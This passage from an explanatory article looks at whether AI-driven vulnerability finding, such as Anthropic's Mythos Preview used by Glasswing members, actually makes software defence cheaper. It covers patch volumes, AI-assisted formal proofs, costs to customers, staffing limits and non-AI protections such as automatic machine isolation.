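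Part of this increase may come from the organizations searching more, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. That matters for judging Mythos, but extra searching is a defensive response whichever model does it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models did the equivalent of a year of test attacks in under three weeks.

NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

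Glasswing's members acted months before officials reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, an exception to the pattern of organizations waiting until they have suffered harm. But the members had unusual help, because Anthropic warned them, gave them the tool and paid for much of its use.

A high number of patches shows that software makers have done a lot of work, but it doesn't show how safe their products have become, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are encouraging. Its developers had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that defenders eventually find most of the flaws an attacker could use, though few programs have been checked as much as curl.

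A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of software flaws, whereas searching for flaws can't show that none are left. A computer can check such a proof automatically, but experts have traditionally needed years to write one. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. If AI can do most of that work, software makers could add this protection much more cheaply.

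Each proof covers only the properties its authors specify. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash from a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size. It wouldn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

### Is defense cheaper for everyone else?

AI has so far reduced the cost of defense mainly for companies that write software. Suppose AI cuts the cost of finding and fixing a flaw from $50,000 to $5,000, and 10,000 organizations each spend $60 of staff time testing and installing the patch. The total cost falls only 7%, from $650,000 to $605,000, because the customers still spend $600,000. If AI also increases the number of patches, customers' total costs rise, and many were already struggling to keep up with patching.

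Cloud customers avoid most of this burden because the supplier installs the fix for everyone. Healey expects AI-based defense to benefit mainly these customers and the "security one percent", organizations with large budgets and mature security teams. Factory equipment, medical devices, old hospital hardware and home routers mostly lack that protection.

Other organizations can buy AI tools but still need people to use them. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 needed people to direct the models and check their work. In the IANS survey, 91% of executives said AI was making their teams more productive, but 81% expected it to create a need for new roles and 69% didn't expect to cut staff because of it. IANS also found that vendors were offering security teams an overwhelming number of AI tools.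 Companies with revenue of $100 million or less spend about $1 million a year on security. If 37% of that goes to staff, they can afford only a few specialists to choose tools and act on the results.

Attackers can also give AI more freedom than defenders can. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are "political". An attacker's AI can usually fail and try again, but a defender's AI that shuts down the wrong machine can stop a business from operating. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defense isn't yet reliable enough.

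MalwareTech points to two protections that need no AI. Windows can give every machine a different administrator password, so an intruder who steals one can't use it everywhere. Most security software for individual computers can automatically disconnect a machine when someone tries to steal its stored passwords. If staff take 30 minutes to approve the disconnection, the average attacker has already moved to another machine, however quickly an AI tool analyzes the alert. Automatic disconnection is much faster, but it will sometimes cut off an innocent employee, and many organizations have put uninterrupted work ahead of security.
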